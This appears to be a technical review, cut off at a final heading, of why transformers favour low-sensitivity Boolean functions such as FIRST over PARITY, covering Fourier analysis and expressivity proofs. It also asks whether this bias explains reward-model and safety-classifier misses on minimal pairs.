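# The bias of transformers toward low-sensitivity functions, and whether it predicts what reward models and safety classifiers miss

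## Sensitivity, parity and the question in dispute

The transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rule's sensitivity is how often its answer changes when one symbol in the input changes. When researchers train transformers on simple rules about strings of zeros and ones, the networks readily learn rules with low sensitivity. They struggle with rules such as parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even, because changing any symbol changes the answer. Developers also use transformers to score a chatbot's answers or flag harmful content, and these graders ought to detect when one word turns a good answer into a bad one. It is an open question whether the preference for low-sensitivity rules on bit strings helps predict which words such graders overlook.

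*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for graders of this kind, gives a pair of answers about Schrödinger's cat. One correctly says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The other is identical except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong. The grader URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A third answer, which keeps the error and adds a decorative clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66, so the added clause changed the score far more than the error did.

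One example is weak evidence, and Liu and colleagues built their benchmark to be hard. On the full benchmark, a leading 2024 grader picked the better answer about 70 percent of the time (guessing would give 50), but only 46.6 percent of the time when the wrong answer had the more attractive style. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, report 76.1 percent on the same benchmark for a grader that lists the differences between two answers before judging them. Several of the models in their comparison date from 2024, so their figures don't show the limit of what the newest graders can do. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), graders had more trouble with factual errors that arose naturally than with subtle errors that a language model had been told to insert. Liu and colleagues deliberately inserted the errors in their wrong chat answers, so one-word swaps may well be easier to catch than natural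 errors.

### What the graders compute

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then updates the vector at every position. Attention adds a weighted average of information from all positions, with weights computed from the vectors, and a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Layer normalisation divides the result by the spread of its entries. When that spread is tiny, the division greatly magnifies small differences, and the magnifying factor is called the layer-norm blowup. A single token in a long text normally has little effect on the average that attention computes, but a large blowup can amplify that effect. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that a transformer whose output depends on most of a long input needs either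 large parameters or a large blowup.

To classify, the network multiplies each entry of the final vector at one position by a learned weight and adds up the products. The sum is called the logit. Its sign determines the label, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1+e<sup>−z</sup>) converts a logit z into a probability. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a logit within a fixed margin of zero counts as no answer. A safety classifier is a transformer classifier whose two labels are "acceptable" and "harmful". Its developer chooses the cut-off between them.

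A reward model, the kind of grader in the cat example, usually has the same anatomy but keeps the number. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score R(x,y), which developers use to train another model or to select among its outputs. Its training data consist of preference judgements, pairs in which someone marked one response as chosen (y<sub>c</sub>) and the other as rejected (y<sub>r</sub>). Training minimises

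$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)\big),$$

which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. If one reads the cat scores through this formula, a lead of 0.01 amounts to a confidence of 50.25 percent that the correct answer is better, barely distinguishable from a coin toss. The third answer's lead of 0.18 over the correct one amounts to 54.5 percent confidence in the wrong direction. (Some newer reward models, RightDiff among them, write out a verdict instead of returning a score.)

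### Sensitivity

The theory deals with a simpler object, a Boolean function f, which gives each string x of n bits one of two labels. The sensitivity at x, s(f,x), is the number of bits that change the label when flipped alone, and it lies between 0 and n. The average sensitivity, as<sub>n</sub>(f), is the mean of s(f,x) over all 2<sup>n</sup> strings. Dividing it by n gives the normalised average sensitivity, which is the chance that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the label. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* that a function picked at random from all Boolean functions will have a normalised value near ½, which makes ½ a useful reference point for calling a function sensitive or insensitive.

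Average sensitivity doesn't show how sensitivity varies across strings, so Kövér and colleagues use the whole sensitivity profile, which counts the strings at each sensitivity value from 0 to n.

A junta, or sparse function, depends on only a small number k of the n input bits, so its average sensitivity cannot exceed k. The parity of four chosen bits in a string of forty, a sparse parity, has an average sensitivity of 4 and a normalised value of 0.1, compared with 40 and 1 for the parity of all forty bits.

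Functions can differ in sensitivity even when their inputs have only three bits. PARITY returns whether the number of ones is even or odd, MAJORITY returns the more common bit, FIRST returns the first bit, and AND returns 1 only for the string 111. The table gives the sensitivity of each function at each of the eight strings.

| String | PARITY | MAJORITY | FIRST | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
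| 001 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 24 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Average sensitivity | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Normalised | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

MAJORITY's column works like this. At 110 the ones lead by two to one, so flipping either 1 hands the majority to the zeros, while flipping the 0 changes nothing, and the sensitivity is 2. At 111 no single flip can overturn the result. The profile of MAJORITY is therefore two strings at sensitivity 0 and six at sensitivity 2. Kövér and colleagues give its maximum on n bits as n/2, rounded down, plus one, which agrees with the 2 in the table. (Hahn and Rofin put it at n, which is too high.)

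On strings of n bits, PARITY has an average sensitivity of n, while MAJORITY's grows only like the square root of n, because in most long strings the majority is too large for one flipped bit to change it. On 101 bits, the two values are 101 and about 8.

AND has the lowest average sensitivity in the table because it gives the same label to seven of the eight strings. It still reaches the same peak as PARITY, since every flip at 111 changes the label. A function that splits the strings evenly between its two labels has an average sensitivity of at least 1, and FIRST has exactly 1. The average can fall below 1 only if one label is rarer than the other, and on longer inputs a conjunction like AND gives one of its labels very rarely.

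### Fourier weight and degree

There is a second way to describe these functions, and much of the theory of what transformers learn uses it. Write the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1, for inputs and outputs alike. The parity of a subset of bits is then simply their product: it is +1 when the subset contains an even number of ones and −1 when it contains an odd number. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, show that every Boolean function is a weighted sum of such parities, in exactly one way:

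$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i ,$$

where S runs over all subsets of the n positions. This is the Fourier expansion of f. The square of a coefficient is the Fourier weight on that subset, and for a Boolean function the weights add up to 1. The degree is the size of the largest subset with a non-zero coefficient.

Average sensitivity can be read straight off the weights:

$$as_n(f)=\sum_{S}|S|\,\hat f(S)^2 .$$

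This is because flipping bit i changes the sign of every product that contains x<sub>i</sub> and leaves every other product unchanged. The chance that the flip changes the label is therefore the total weight on subsets that contain i. Adding these chances over all n bits counts the weight on each subset S |S| times, once for each member.

MAJORITY on three bits gives a check on the table. Its expansion is

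$$\tfrac12 x_1+\tfrac12 x_2+\tfrac12 x_3-\tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Each coefficient squares to ¼. The three single bits together have weight ¾ at size 1, and the triple has weight ¼ at size 3, so the average size is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5, which matches the count. (O'Donnell and Tan's notes print the two weights as ½ and ½, which would make the average 2, but their own coefficients give ¾ and ¼.) PARITY has all its weight on the triple, for an average of 3, and FIRST has all its weight on one single bit, for an average of 1. AND has a constant term of ¾ and a coefficient of size ¼ for each of the seven non-empty subsets. Each of those seven coefficients squares to 1/16, and the subsets' sizes add up to 12, so the average is 12/16 = 0.75.

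So average sensitivity is a kind of average degree, and it can be far below the degree itself. PARITY, MAJORITY and AND all have degree 3, but the degree-3 term carries all of PARITY's weight and only a sixteenth of AND's. Hao Huang proved in 2019 that a function's maximum sensitivity is at least the square root of its degree, so a function of high degree must be fairly sensitive on some input, though its average sensitivity can still be low. This matters when comparing explanations, because a bias toward low degree and a bias toward low average sensitivity lead to the same prediction about PARITY but can lead to different predictions about AND.

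### Missed and false distinctions

The two cat answers form a minimal pair, two texts that differ by a small edit and should get different labels. A sharp failure is a bad output that a small edit would turn into an acceptable one, or the reverse. The "entanglement" answer is one. An invented example for a safety classifier is the pair "never mix bleach and ammonia" and "always mix bleach and ammonia".

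A grader can make two opposite errors on such edits. It makes a missed distinction when the right label changes but its score stays the same, as very nearly happens with the scores of 4.48 and 4.47. It makes a false distinction when its score changes but the right label does not, as happens between the short and long wrong answers if the score should track correctness.

False distinctions can substantially lower a reward model's accuracy. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a set of tests that make innocuous changes to a prompt and its responses, such as putting quotation marks around them or adding the comment "# bad" after each line of good code, and it reports large drops in accuracy even under minor edits. The drop varies a lot with the edit, though. In *reWordBench* (2025), the source of those tests, none of ten reward models lost more than about four percentage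 points of accuracy when one randomly chosen word was deleted.

A bias toward low-sensitivity functions favors labels that rarely change when the input changes slightly. It seems to predict that reward models and safety classifiers will miss small differences that should change the label. Graders that react to quotation marks make the opposite error, changing a label that should stay the same, so the bias alone doesn't explain them.

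### Two claims

The dispute conflates two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that transformers are biased toward functions of low average sensitivity. Bhattamishra and colleagues found this bias in both untrained networks with random weights and trained ones. Hahn and Rofin explain why it should exist by proving that, on long inputs, a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function sits in a sharp minimum, a setting of the weights where the loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly. The second claim is that this bias predicts which distinctions a reward model or safety classifier will miss. The second claim follows from the first only with several further premises, so it could be false even if the bias is real.

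For the bias to predict these misses, the correct labelling of text would have to be highly sensitive, and minimal pairs do not establish that. Under FIRST, every string is one flip away from a string with the opposite label, yet the average sensitivity is only 1 and transformers learn the function well at ordinary lengths. The cat answers resemble FIRST more than PARITY to the extent that one word determines the label and many of the others could be replaced with synonyms without changing it. An error on a sensitive input may also have another cause. A learner that always returns 0 agrees with AND on seven of the eight three-bit strings and fails only on 111, the most sensitive one, but the rarity of 111 in the training data may explain that failure just as well as a bias against sensitivity.

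The preference would also have to hold for language as well as bit strings. Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs and covers encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. They leave open whether it extends to decoders, in which each position sees only what came before. Many reward models start from pretrained decoders. Averaging over all bit strings also has no obvious counterpart in text, because most random token changes produce nonsense, and researchers disagree about what should replace that average.

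The bias toward low-sensitivity functions would also have to cause the misses. A grader can also miss a distinction because its training data never contained it, because of label noise (random corruption of the labels), or because a shortcut such as length predicted the preferences well enough. Liu and colleagues attribute the 4.66 to length.

Hahn and Rofin write that their results alone have no implications for real-world generalisation, since a bias toward low sensitivity may help or hurt depending on the task. Their theory suggests that transformers generalise well to the extent that real data have bounded sensitivity. If the right way to grade text mostly has low sensitivity, the bias would on balance make graders better.

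## Experiments in which transformers settle on low-sensitivity functions

Bhattamishra and colleagues found the first evidence that transformers favor low-sensitivity functions in 2022, when they compared transformers with LSTMs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at each step. Many kinds of neural network lean toward simple functions, so the comparison gives some idea of how much of that lean is peculiar to transformers.

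### Networks with random weights

The first experiment involved no training. A classifier with random weights gives every string a label, so it already computes a Boolean function. Sampling many such classifiers shows which functions are common among the possible weight settings. The researchers drew the weights in four ways. Two gave large weights (uniform between −10 and 10, and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10). The other two were the uniform and normal versions of Xavier initialisation, a standard method for setting weights before training, which scales them according to the network's width. The researchers mostly used 20-bit strings and estimated each network's sensitivity from 10,000 of them.

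With large weights, most transformers had very low normalised average sensitivity, while LSTMs had higher values. With Xavier weights, both designs had low values, but the transformers' were still lower. The difference was therefore clearest at weights larger than those training normally starts from. Even the LSTMs stayed below ½, the typical value for a function picked at random, so both designs are biased toward low sensitivity, the transformer more strongly.

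In the tests with uniform weights, adding layers raised sensitivity in both transformers and recurrent networks (the family that includes LSTMs), but 12-layer transformers were still much more biased toward low sensitivity than single-layer recurrent networks. Sensitivity was even lower in wider transformers and on longer strings, while the LSTMs' sensitivity stayed high even at 200 bits.

The researchers also checked how often random networks compute PARITY. There are 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, Boolean functions on 5 bits, so a function picked uniformly at random has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being PARITY. Of ten million random LSTMs, about one in 30,000 computed it, but none of ten million random transformers did.

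These counts are relevant to training if we treat the share of random networks that compute a function as that function's prior probability. Functions that fit the training data perfectly all explain it equally well, so the data don't change their relative odds. If one such function is a thousand times as common as another among random networks, it remains a thousand times as likely. Ordinary training doesn't draw random weights until one set fits, but Bhattamishra and colleagues cite Mingard and colleagues (2021), who found across a range of networks and datasets that training arrives at functions with roughly the probabilities such a search would give.

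### Fitting random labels

To see how training changes sensitivity, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on sets of 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks reproduced every label. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but the transformers ended with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. The final comparison covered 15 datasets, with 100 trained networks for each.

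Random labels make this a fairly clean test of preference. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits, and the odds that a random sample of 1,000 contains even one pair differing in a single bit are about 1 in 55,000. The training data therefore contain practically no direct evidence about what a flip should do, and a network's final sensitivity depends on how it fills in the labels of strings outside the sample. (On two datasets of reviews labelled by sentiment, sensitivity also rose during training, but the transformers did not finish lower.)

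### All forty bits, or four of them

In the next experiments, the researchers trained transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 strings of 40 bits, with labels that followed a rule, and tested them on 10,000 others. LSTMs learned PARITY easily across many settings, while transformers struggled even to fit the training data. When the label was the parity of only four of the 40 bits, transformers labelled new strings correctly, whereas LSTMs memorised every training label but scored close to 50 percent on new strings, no better than guessing. Both designs learned both tasks on strings of up to 20 bits.

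A second dataset mixed the two rules. It had 15,000 strings of 30 bits, and the label was PARITY if the first bit was 1 and the parity of four bits if it was 0. The LSTMs fitted all the training labels, but on new strings they were nearly always right under the PARITY rule and right only half the time under the four-bit rule. The transformers were nearly always right under the four-bit rule and right only half the time under PARITY. Their training accuracy levelled off at about 75 percent, which is what a network gets if it learns one half of the data and guesses on the other.

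Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge that the designs may suit different tasks. A network that reads one symbol at a time needs to store only whether the count of ones so far is odd or even to compute PARITY, but to compute the parity of four chosen positions, it must also track where it is in the string.

### Noisy labels

The researchers also flipped between 5 and 20 percent of the training labels for the four-bit sparse parity, and transformers still classified clean test strings perfectly. Their training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels (90 percent with 10 percent noise, for example), so they had learned the rule without fitting the corrupted labels. Some began to memorise those labels too after much longer training. LSTMs memorised all the training labels, including the corrupted ones, and stayed at chance on new strings.

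The result was similar for ten randomly chosen juntas, each a function of five of 50 input bits. With 10 percent label noise, transformers generalised perfectly, while LSTMs struggled to exceed 75 percent test accuracy even when they had fitted every training label.

This robustness is plausibly linked to low sensitivity. Under a five-bit junta on 50 bits, flipping any of the 45 irrelevant bits leaves the label unchanged. If a network memorises one wrong label but gets the neighbouring strings right, those 45 flips now change the label, and the sensitivity at that string jumps from at most 5 to at least 45. Consistent with this, the LSTMs that overfitted had learned functions much more sensitive than the target, while the transformers matched the target's sensitivity. An isolated but genuine exception to a rule would raise sensitivity as much as a wrong label does, so a preference for low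 sensitivity that filters out noise could also filter out the exception.

Bhattamishra and colleagues allow that the low-sensitivity bias could be related to transformers' success on sparse parity, but write that it is "not a direct explanation for their performance". There are 91,390 ways to choose four bits from 40, and the parity of any of these choices has an average sensitivity of 4. Because these parities are all equally sensitive, a preference for low sensitivity cannot pick out the right four bits, though it can work against memorising the training set.

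### Where the advantage runs out

Transformers cannot learn every sparse function from a practical number of examples. With 10 percent label noise, they learned every function of three bits among 50, but the researchers could not get them to generalise well with five relevant bits among 100. Transformers could learn the parity of four bits among 40 from as few as 2,500 examples, but with 1,000 they overfitted in every run.

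Transformers lost most of their advantage over LSTMs when the strings varied in length. In these tests, Bhattamishra and colleagues inserted a third symbol at random places in the string, which changed its length and moved the relevant bits but did not affect the label. Transformers and LSTMs both learned the parity of five bits on strings shorter than about 40 symbols, and the majority of five bits on strings shorter than about 100, but neither generalised well on longer strings. Transformers did better only when the lengths hardly varied. The researchers regard these functions as having low sensitivity in an informal sense, and they report the result as evidence against their own hypothesis. It suggests that the transformers' success on sparse functions depended partly on the relevant bits always being in the same place.

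### Strings longer than those in training

Older experiments tested whether networks trained on short strings could handle longer ones. In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained small networks to predict at each step which symbols could legally come next. On PARITY, transformers got 68.7 percent of strings right at the lengths used in training and none at greater lengths. LSTMs got every string right in both cases.

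The scoring counted a string as correct only if the network was right at every step. A network that was right on 99 percent of steps, with independent errors, would score about 61 percent on strings of 50 symbols and 37 percent on strings of 100. A network could therefore score zero even if most of its individual predictions were right.

Another result from the 2020 experiments makes it doubtful that sensitivity alone causes failures on longer strings. One task was to recognise strings made of an even number of *a*'s, in an alphabet with no other letter. With only one letter, no symbol can be flipped, so the task has no sensitivity in the sense used here. Transformers scored 100 percent on it at the training lengths and zero on longer strings. Performance depended on how the network encoded position. Without residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer, a network with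 standard position encodings scored near zero even at the training lengths, while one with an encoding that alternated between +1 and −1 scored 100 percent at both. The same encoding failed completely when the number of *a*'s had to be a multiple of four. So some of a transformer's failure on long PARITY strings may come from how it encodes positions and counts, and failures at a fixed length are better evidence about sensitivity.

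Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, repeated the comparison with networks that accept or reject a whole string. They trained the networks on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. About half of the strings in each set should be accepted. The table gives the networks' accuracies for five of the 18 languages tested, and each rule's average sensitivity on random 40-bit strings, which follows from the definition. "Mean" is the average of ten runs in which the networks saw no string longer than 40 symbols before the test. "Best" is the highest score among 40 networks for which the researchers used strings of up to 80 symbols to decide when to stop training.

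| Accept the string if | Average sensitivity | Transformer, mean | Transformer, best | LSTM, mean | LSTM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it has an odd number of ones (Parity) | 40 | 56% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| it has more ones than zeros (Majority) | 5 | 97% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| its first and last bits match (Even Pairs) | 2 | 99% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| it starts with 1 (First) | 1 | 98% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
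| it repeats 01 throughout (Repeat 01) | almost 0 | 72% | 86% | 97% | 100% |

The first four rows fit the low-sensitivity account well. Butoi and colleagues contrast Parity with Even Pairs and First, and note that Delétang and colleagues (2023) also found that transformers struggle on Parity. But Delétang and colleagues trained networks to turn one string into another instead of accepting or rejecting it, and their transformers struggled on Even Pairs too. Transformers' difficulty with Parity therefore seems to depend less on the form of the task than their success on Even Pairs does.

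Repeat 01 doesn't fit the pattern, at least if sensitivity is averaged over all strings. Only one of the 1.1 trillion 40-bit strings should be accepted, so for nearly all strings, flipping one bit doesn't change the label. But flipping any bit of the acceptable string does, so its sensitivity is 40. Acceptable strings made up about half of the test, yet they have almost no weight in an average over random strings. Butoi and colleagues also found that the transformer did worst on unacceptable strings that were only one or two edits away from an acceptable one, although the training data contained many such strings. This is the closest these experiments come to showing a failure on sharp distinctions. Length may also have contributed, because most test strings were longer than any in the training set.

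### The spread of sensitivity across strings

Kövér and colleagues measured whole sensitivity profiles, using strings of 100 bits. They also drew random weights under four schemes and sampled 500 transformers of two to six layers for each scheme. For the uniform and Gaussian schemes, they used smaller values than in the 2022 experiments. Under all four schemes, the vast majority of strings had a sensitivity of 0 or close to it. In a random Boolean function, by contrast, a given string has sensitivity 0 only if all 100 of its neighbours share its label, which has a probability of 2<sup>−100</sup>. On average, such a function therefore has one string with sensitivity 0 among all 2<sup>100</sup>.

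Some of this pattern may have a mundane cause, which is that a network with random weights often gives nearly every string the same label. Because average sensitivity counts each Fourier weight once per member of its subset, it cannot be smaller than the total weight on non-empty subsets. If p is the share of strings with the rarer label, that total is 4p(1−p), and therefore

$$as_n(f)\ \ge\ 4p(1-p).$$

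A network with an average sensitivity of 0.1 must give the same label to at least 97 percent of strings. Kövér and colleagues report average sensitivities tightly clustered near zero, so many of their untrained networks are probably close to constant. Favoring constant functions is one way of favoring low sensitivity, but it is little evidence about which functions a network favors among those that use both labels equally often.

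Their trained networks are more informative on that point, because FIRST, MAJORITY and PARITY all split the strings evenly or almost evenly. Every transformer trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned it perfectly. The sensitivities clustered at the correct values, which are 1 for FIRST, and 0 and about half the string length for MAJORITY. Networks trained on PARITY had higher sensitivity on some strings, but none reached the correct sensitivity of 100 on every string. The same happened with sparse parities of 5 to 50 bits, which also fell short of their correct sensitivities.

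### What average sensitivity leaves unexplained

The experiments support the claim that transformers are more biased toward low-sensitivity functions than LSTMs are. The networks were small by current standards, started from random weights and were trained mostly on uniformly random bits. The bias does not rule out learning high-sensitivity functions, since training raises sensitivity and transformers did learn PARITY on 20 bits.

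Average sensitivity also fails to rank functions by difficulty. On 100 bits, MAJORITY has an average sensitivity of about 8 and the parity of five chosen bits has an average of 5. Yet transformers learned MAJORITY perfectly and had trouble with the five-bit parity in experiments by both Bhattamishra and colleagues and Kövér and colleagues. The profile seems to explain the difference between these two functions better, since about 84 percent of strings have a sensitivity of 0 under MAJORITY and none do under the five-bit parity. But no string has a sensitivity of 0 under FIRST either, which transformers also learned perfectly.

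Fourier weight on single bits puts the three functions in the right order. FIRST has all its weight there, MAJORITY has about 63 percent, and the five-bit parity has none. But a lack of weight on single bits doesn't always prevent learning either. The parity of four bits among 40 also has none, and transformers learned it even with a fifth of the training labels flipped.

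## The view that transformers cannot represent parity

The oldest explanation for the failures on PARITY is that no setting of a transformer's weights can compute it on long strings, so training cannot succeed. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved this for a simplified kind of attention and proved a weaker result for the kind that real models use. Hahn was also concerned with language, because evaluating a statement with many nested negations requires working out whether their number is odd or even.

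### Hard attention

A transformer layer usually contains several attention heads, each of which does its own averaging. A head gives every position a score. In ordinary soft attention, a position's weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, so every position gets some weight. In hard attention, the head copies only the vector from the highest-scoring position.

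Hahn shows that fixing a small share of the input bits can make a hard-attention network ignore almost all the others. For each head in the first layer, he ranks the positions by the highest score each could reach. If a position near the top holds the bit that gives it its highest score, the head never attends to a position further down, so it depends only on the few positions near the top. Hahn chooses which bits to fix partly at random and proves that some choice does this for every head at once. He then repeats the step for each later layer.

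At the end, any share of the bits below 100 percent, such as 90 percent, can still be free, but the output depends on at most c of them, where c does not grow with the string's length. On a long enough string, some free bit has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity, so the network must be wrong on one of the two strings.

"Long enough" can mean extremely long. In the proof, each layer raises the number of bits that can affect a vector from c to c(2<sup>c</sup>kH + 1), where H is the number of heads and k is a constant that must be large. With one head per layer and k set to only 10, the bound is 21 bits after one layer and about 440 million after two.

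The argument also fits poorly with what transformers learn easily. It applies to MAJORITY, because fixing a tenth of the bits does not determine the majority, yet real transformers learn MAJORITY well. It does not apply to AND, since a single 0 settles the answer and an attention head can search for one.

### Soft attention and the 1/n bound

For soft attention, Hahn bounded the network's confidence instead of its accuracy. (Proving that soft attention cannot evaluate logical formulas perfectly would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory.) He showed that changing one of n tokens moves the final vector by at most a constant divided by n. The reasoning has four steps:

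1. If the weights are fixed and the position encodings are bounded, every score lies between −A and A for some fixed A. A position gets the most weight when it scores A and all the others score −A, which gives

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+(n-1)e^{-A}}\ \le\ \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}.$$

2. Flip bit i. Before the first layer, only the vector at position i changes, by some fixed amount. Every other position receives that change through an average in which position i has a weight of order 1/n, so its own vector moves by order 1/n.
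3. In the next layer, each of these other positions again averages over all n vectors. One of them has changed by a constant amount but has a weight of order 1/n. The rest have changed by only order 1/n, and their weights add up to at most 1. Both contributions are of order 1/n.
4. The feed-forward network can stretch a change by no more than a fixed factor. The number of layers is also fixed, so the constants multiply but the factor of 1/n remains.

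The flip also changes the attention weights. Hahn's written proof leaves out these changes, but their effect is also of order 1/n. With A = 1, one token can have at most 7 percent of a head's attention weight among 100 tokens, and at most 0.7 percent among 1,000.

Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, so a network that classifies both correctly must give them logits on opposite sides of zero. If the logits are also within order 1/n of each other, both are close to zero when the strings are long, and the network gives each label a probability of about ½. Its cross-entropy, which rises as the correct labels get less probability, then approaches 1 bit per string, the same as for a coin toss. The network could still classify every string correctly, and it would fail only under a standard that requires a minimum margin, like that of Kövér and colleagues.

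Hahn noted that one can build a transformer that is perfect up to any chosen length, and that his results may not be conclusive evidence about practical systems. Later accounts sometimes drop the distinction between accuracy and confidence. A 2026 survey, *Not All Attention Is Equal*, lists Hahn's assumptions about smoothness and bounded activations but reports that under them self-attention "cannot compute parity" at arbitrary lengths, which is more than he proved for soft attention.

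### A transformer that computes PARITY

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) answered Hahn by writing down the weights of a two-layer transformer that computes PARITY for inputs of every length. The transformer counts the ones, finds the position whose number equals the count, and checks whether that position is odd or even.

A special token sits at position 0, and the network gives its answer there. In the first layer, a head attends equally to all n tokens, which yields k/n, where k is the number of ones. The position encoding supplies i/n at position i. The feed-forward network compares the two values and outputs 1/n where i equals k and 0 elsewhere. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even positions, and the network subtracts the even head's output from the odd head's. For the string 1011000, k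 is 3, so the feed-forward output is nonzero only at position 3, and the logit is positive because 3 is odd.

When n is even, the size of the logit is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c controls how strongly the two heads favor their positions. Since tanh(c) is always below 1, the logit at n = 100 is within 0.0002 of zero, so the confidence is at most 50.005 percent. This low confidence is consistent with Hahn's bound, but the logit always has the correct sign, and the researchers' implementation made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits.

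Layer normalisation can make the same network's predictions confident. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that puts the logit s and −s into an otherwise zero vector, then normalises the vector. Dividing by the spread gives the same two values however small s was, and the output weights can scale them up by any amount. Hahn's bound assumes that no operation magnifies small changes without limit, so it does not apply to a network with this layer.

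In practice, implementations add a small constant ε to the variance before dividing, which caps the magnification at 1/√ε. With ε = 10<sup>−5</sup>, which Chiang and Cholak used in training, the cap is about 316, so one normalisation can raise a logit of 0.0002 to at most about 0.06. Hahn's bound then holds again with a larger constant. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, the cross-entropy still rose toward 1 bit as the strings grew.

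### Scaling attention with length

Chiang and Cholak's other remedy was for FIRST, where attention to the first token weakens as strings get longer. If a head scores the first token c higher than each of the others, that token's weight is e<sup>c</sup>/(e<sup>c</sup> + n − 1). It outweighs all the others combined only if c exceeds log(n − 1), which is about 4.6 for 100 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000. Training on short strings does little to push c high enough for long ones. Transformers trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than chance on 1,000-bit strings.

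Multiplying every attention score by log n fixed this. The factor e<sup>c</sup> becomes n<sup>c</sup>, so with c = 1 the first token keeps about half the weight at any length. Networks trained this way on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 bits all had perfect accuracy on strings of 1,000 bits. The scaling also helped in English-to-Vietnamese translation when the training sentences had at most 20 tokens and the test sentences were longer. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 11.4 to 12.4. Scaling made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths.

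### Training does not find the construction

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers on PARITY, with the same numbers of layers and heads and the same position encodings as their construction. The networks did not learn it, in this setup or in many others the researchers tried. (The vectors had 16 entries in the main setup, slightly fewer than the 18 that the construction uses with layer normalisation, so it may not have fitted exactly.)

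They illustrated the difficulty by varying the weight that computes k/n. The correct weight is 1. If a string contains 500 ones, raising the weight to 1.002 makes the network mark position 501 instead of 500, which flips the answer. The loss oscillated so fast as the weight changed that gradient descent would struggle to find the solution again even from a short distance away. Hahn and Rofin's theorem about sharp minima later generalised this observation.

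### How many layers PARITY needs

Chiang and Cholak's construction left open whether one layer is enough. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that it isn't. If a one-layer transformer of fixed size computes a function at every length, the function's average sensitivity on strings of length n grows no faster than √n times a power of log n. PARITY's average sensitivity is n, so the minimum is two layers. The theorem covers soft attention with unlimited precision and any position encoding, even one that depends on the string's length. It holds for both encoders and decoders, because in both the last position produces the output and can attend to the whole string.

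In a single layer, a head's output at the last position is one sum divided by another, and each bit contributes its own term to each sum. The rest of the network applies a fixed set of operations to these ratios. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the label therefore depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, each of fixed degree. Daniel Kane proved that, on average, flipping a bit changes such a sign for at most about √n of the bits, up to logarithmic factors. This limit is nearly exact, because MAJORITY has average sensitivity of order √n and a single head can compute it by averaging the bits and comparing the result with ½.

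The limit applies only to networks of fixed size. Hsu (2026) points out in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* that one layer is enough if the feed-forward network can grow with the string, because a large enough network can compute parity from the share of ones. Hsu also proves that if a ratio of polynomials of degree p replaces the feed-forward network, the number of heads times p must be at least n/4 to compute parity on strings of length n.

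*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) shows that without a feed-forward network, k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1. Multiplying out the denominators turns the network's decision into the sign of a sum whose terms each depend on at most k bits, so each term does not depend on at least one of the k + 1. If a term's values are added for every string of even parity and subtracted for every string of odd parity, the total is zero, because flipping a bit the term does not depend on pairs each string with one of opposite parity on which the term has the same value. The whole sum, totaled over all strings in the same way, must therefore also give zero. This could not happen if its sign always matched the parity, because every string's contribution to the total would then have the same sign.

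PARITY needs fairly few heads, 40 for 40 bits, whereas almost all Boolean functions of n bits need at least on the order of 2<sup>n</sup>/n² heads.

### Constructions with fewer special assumptions

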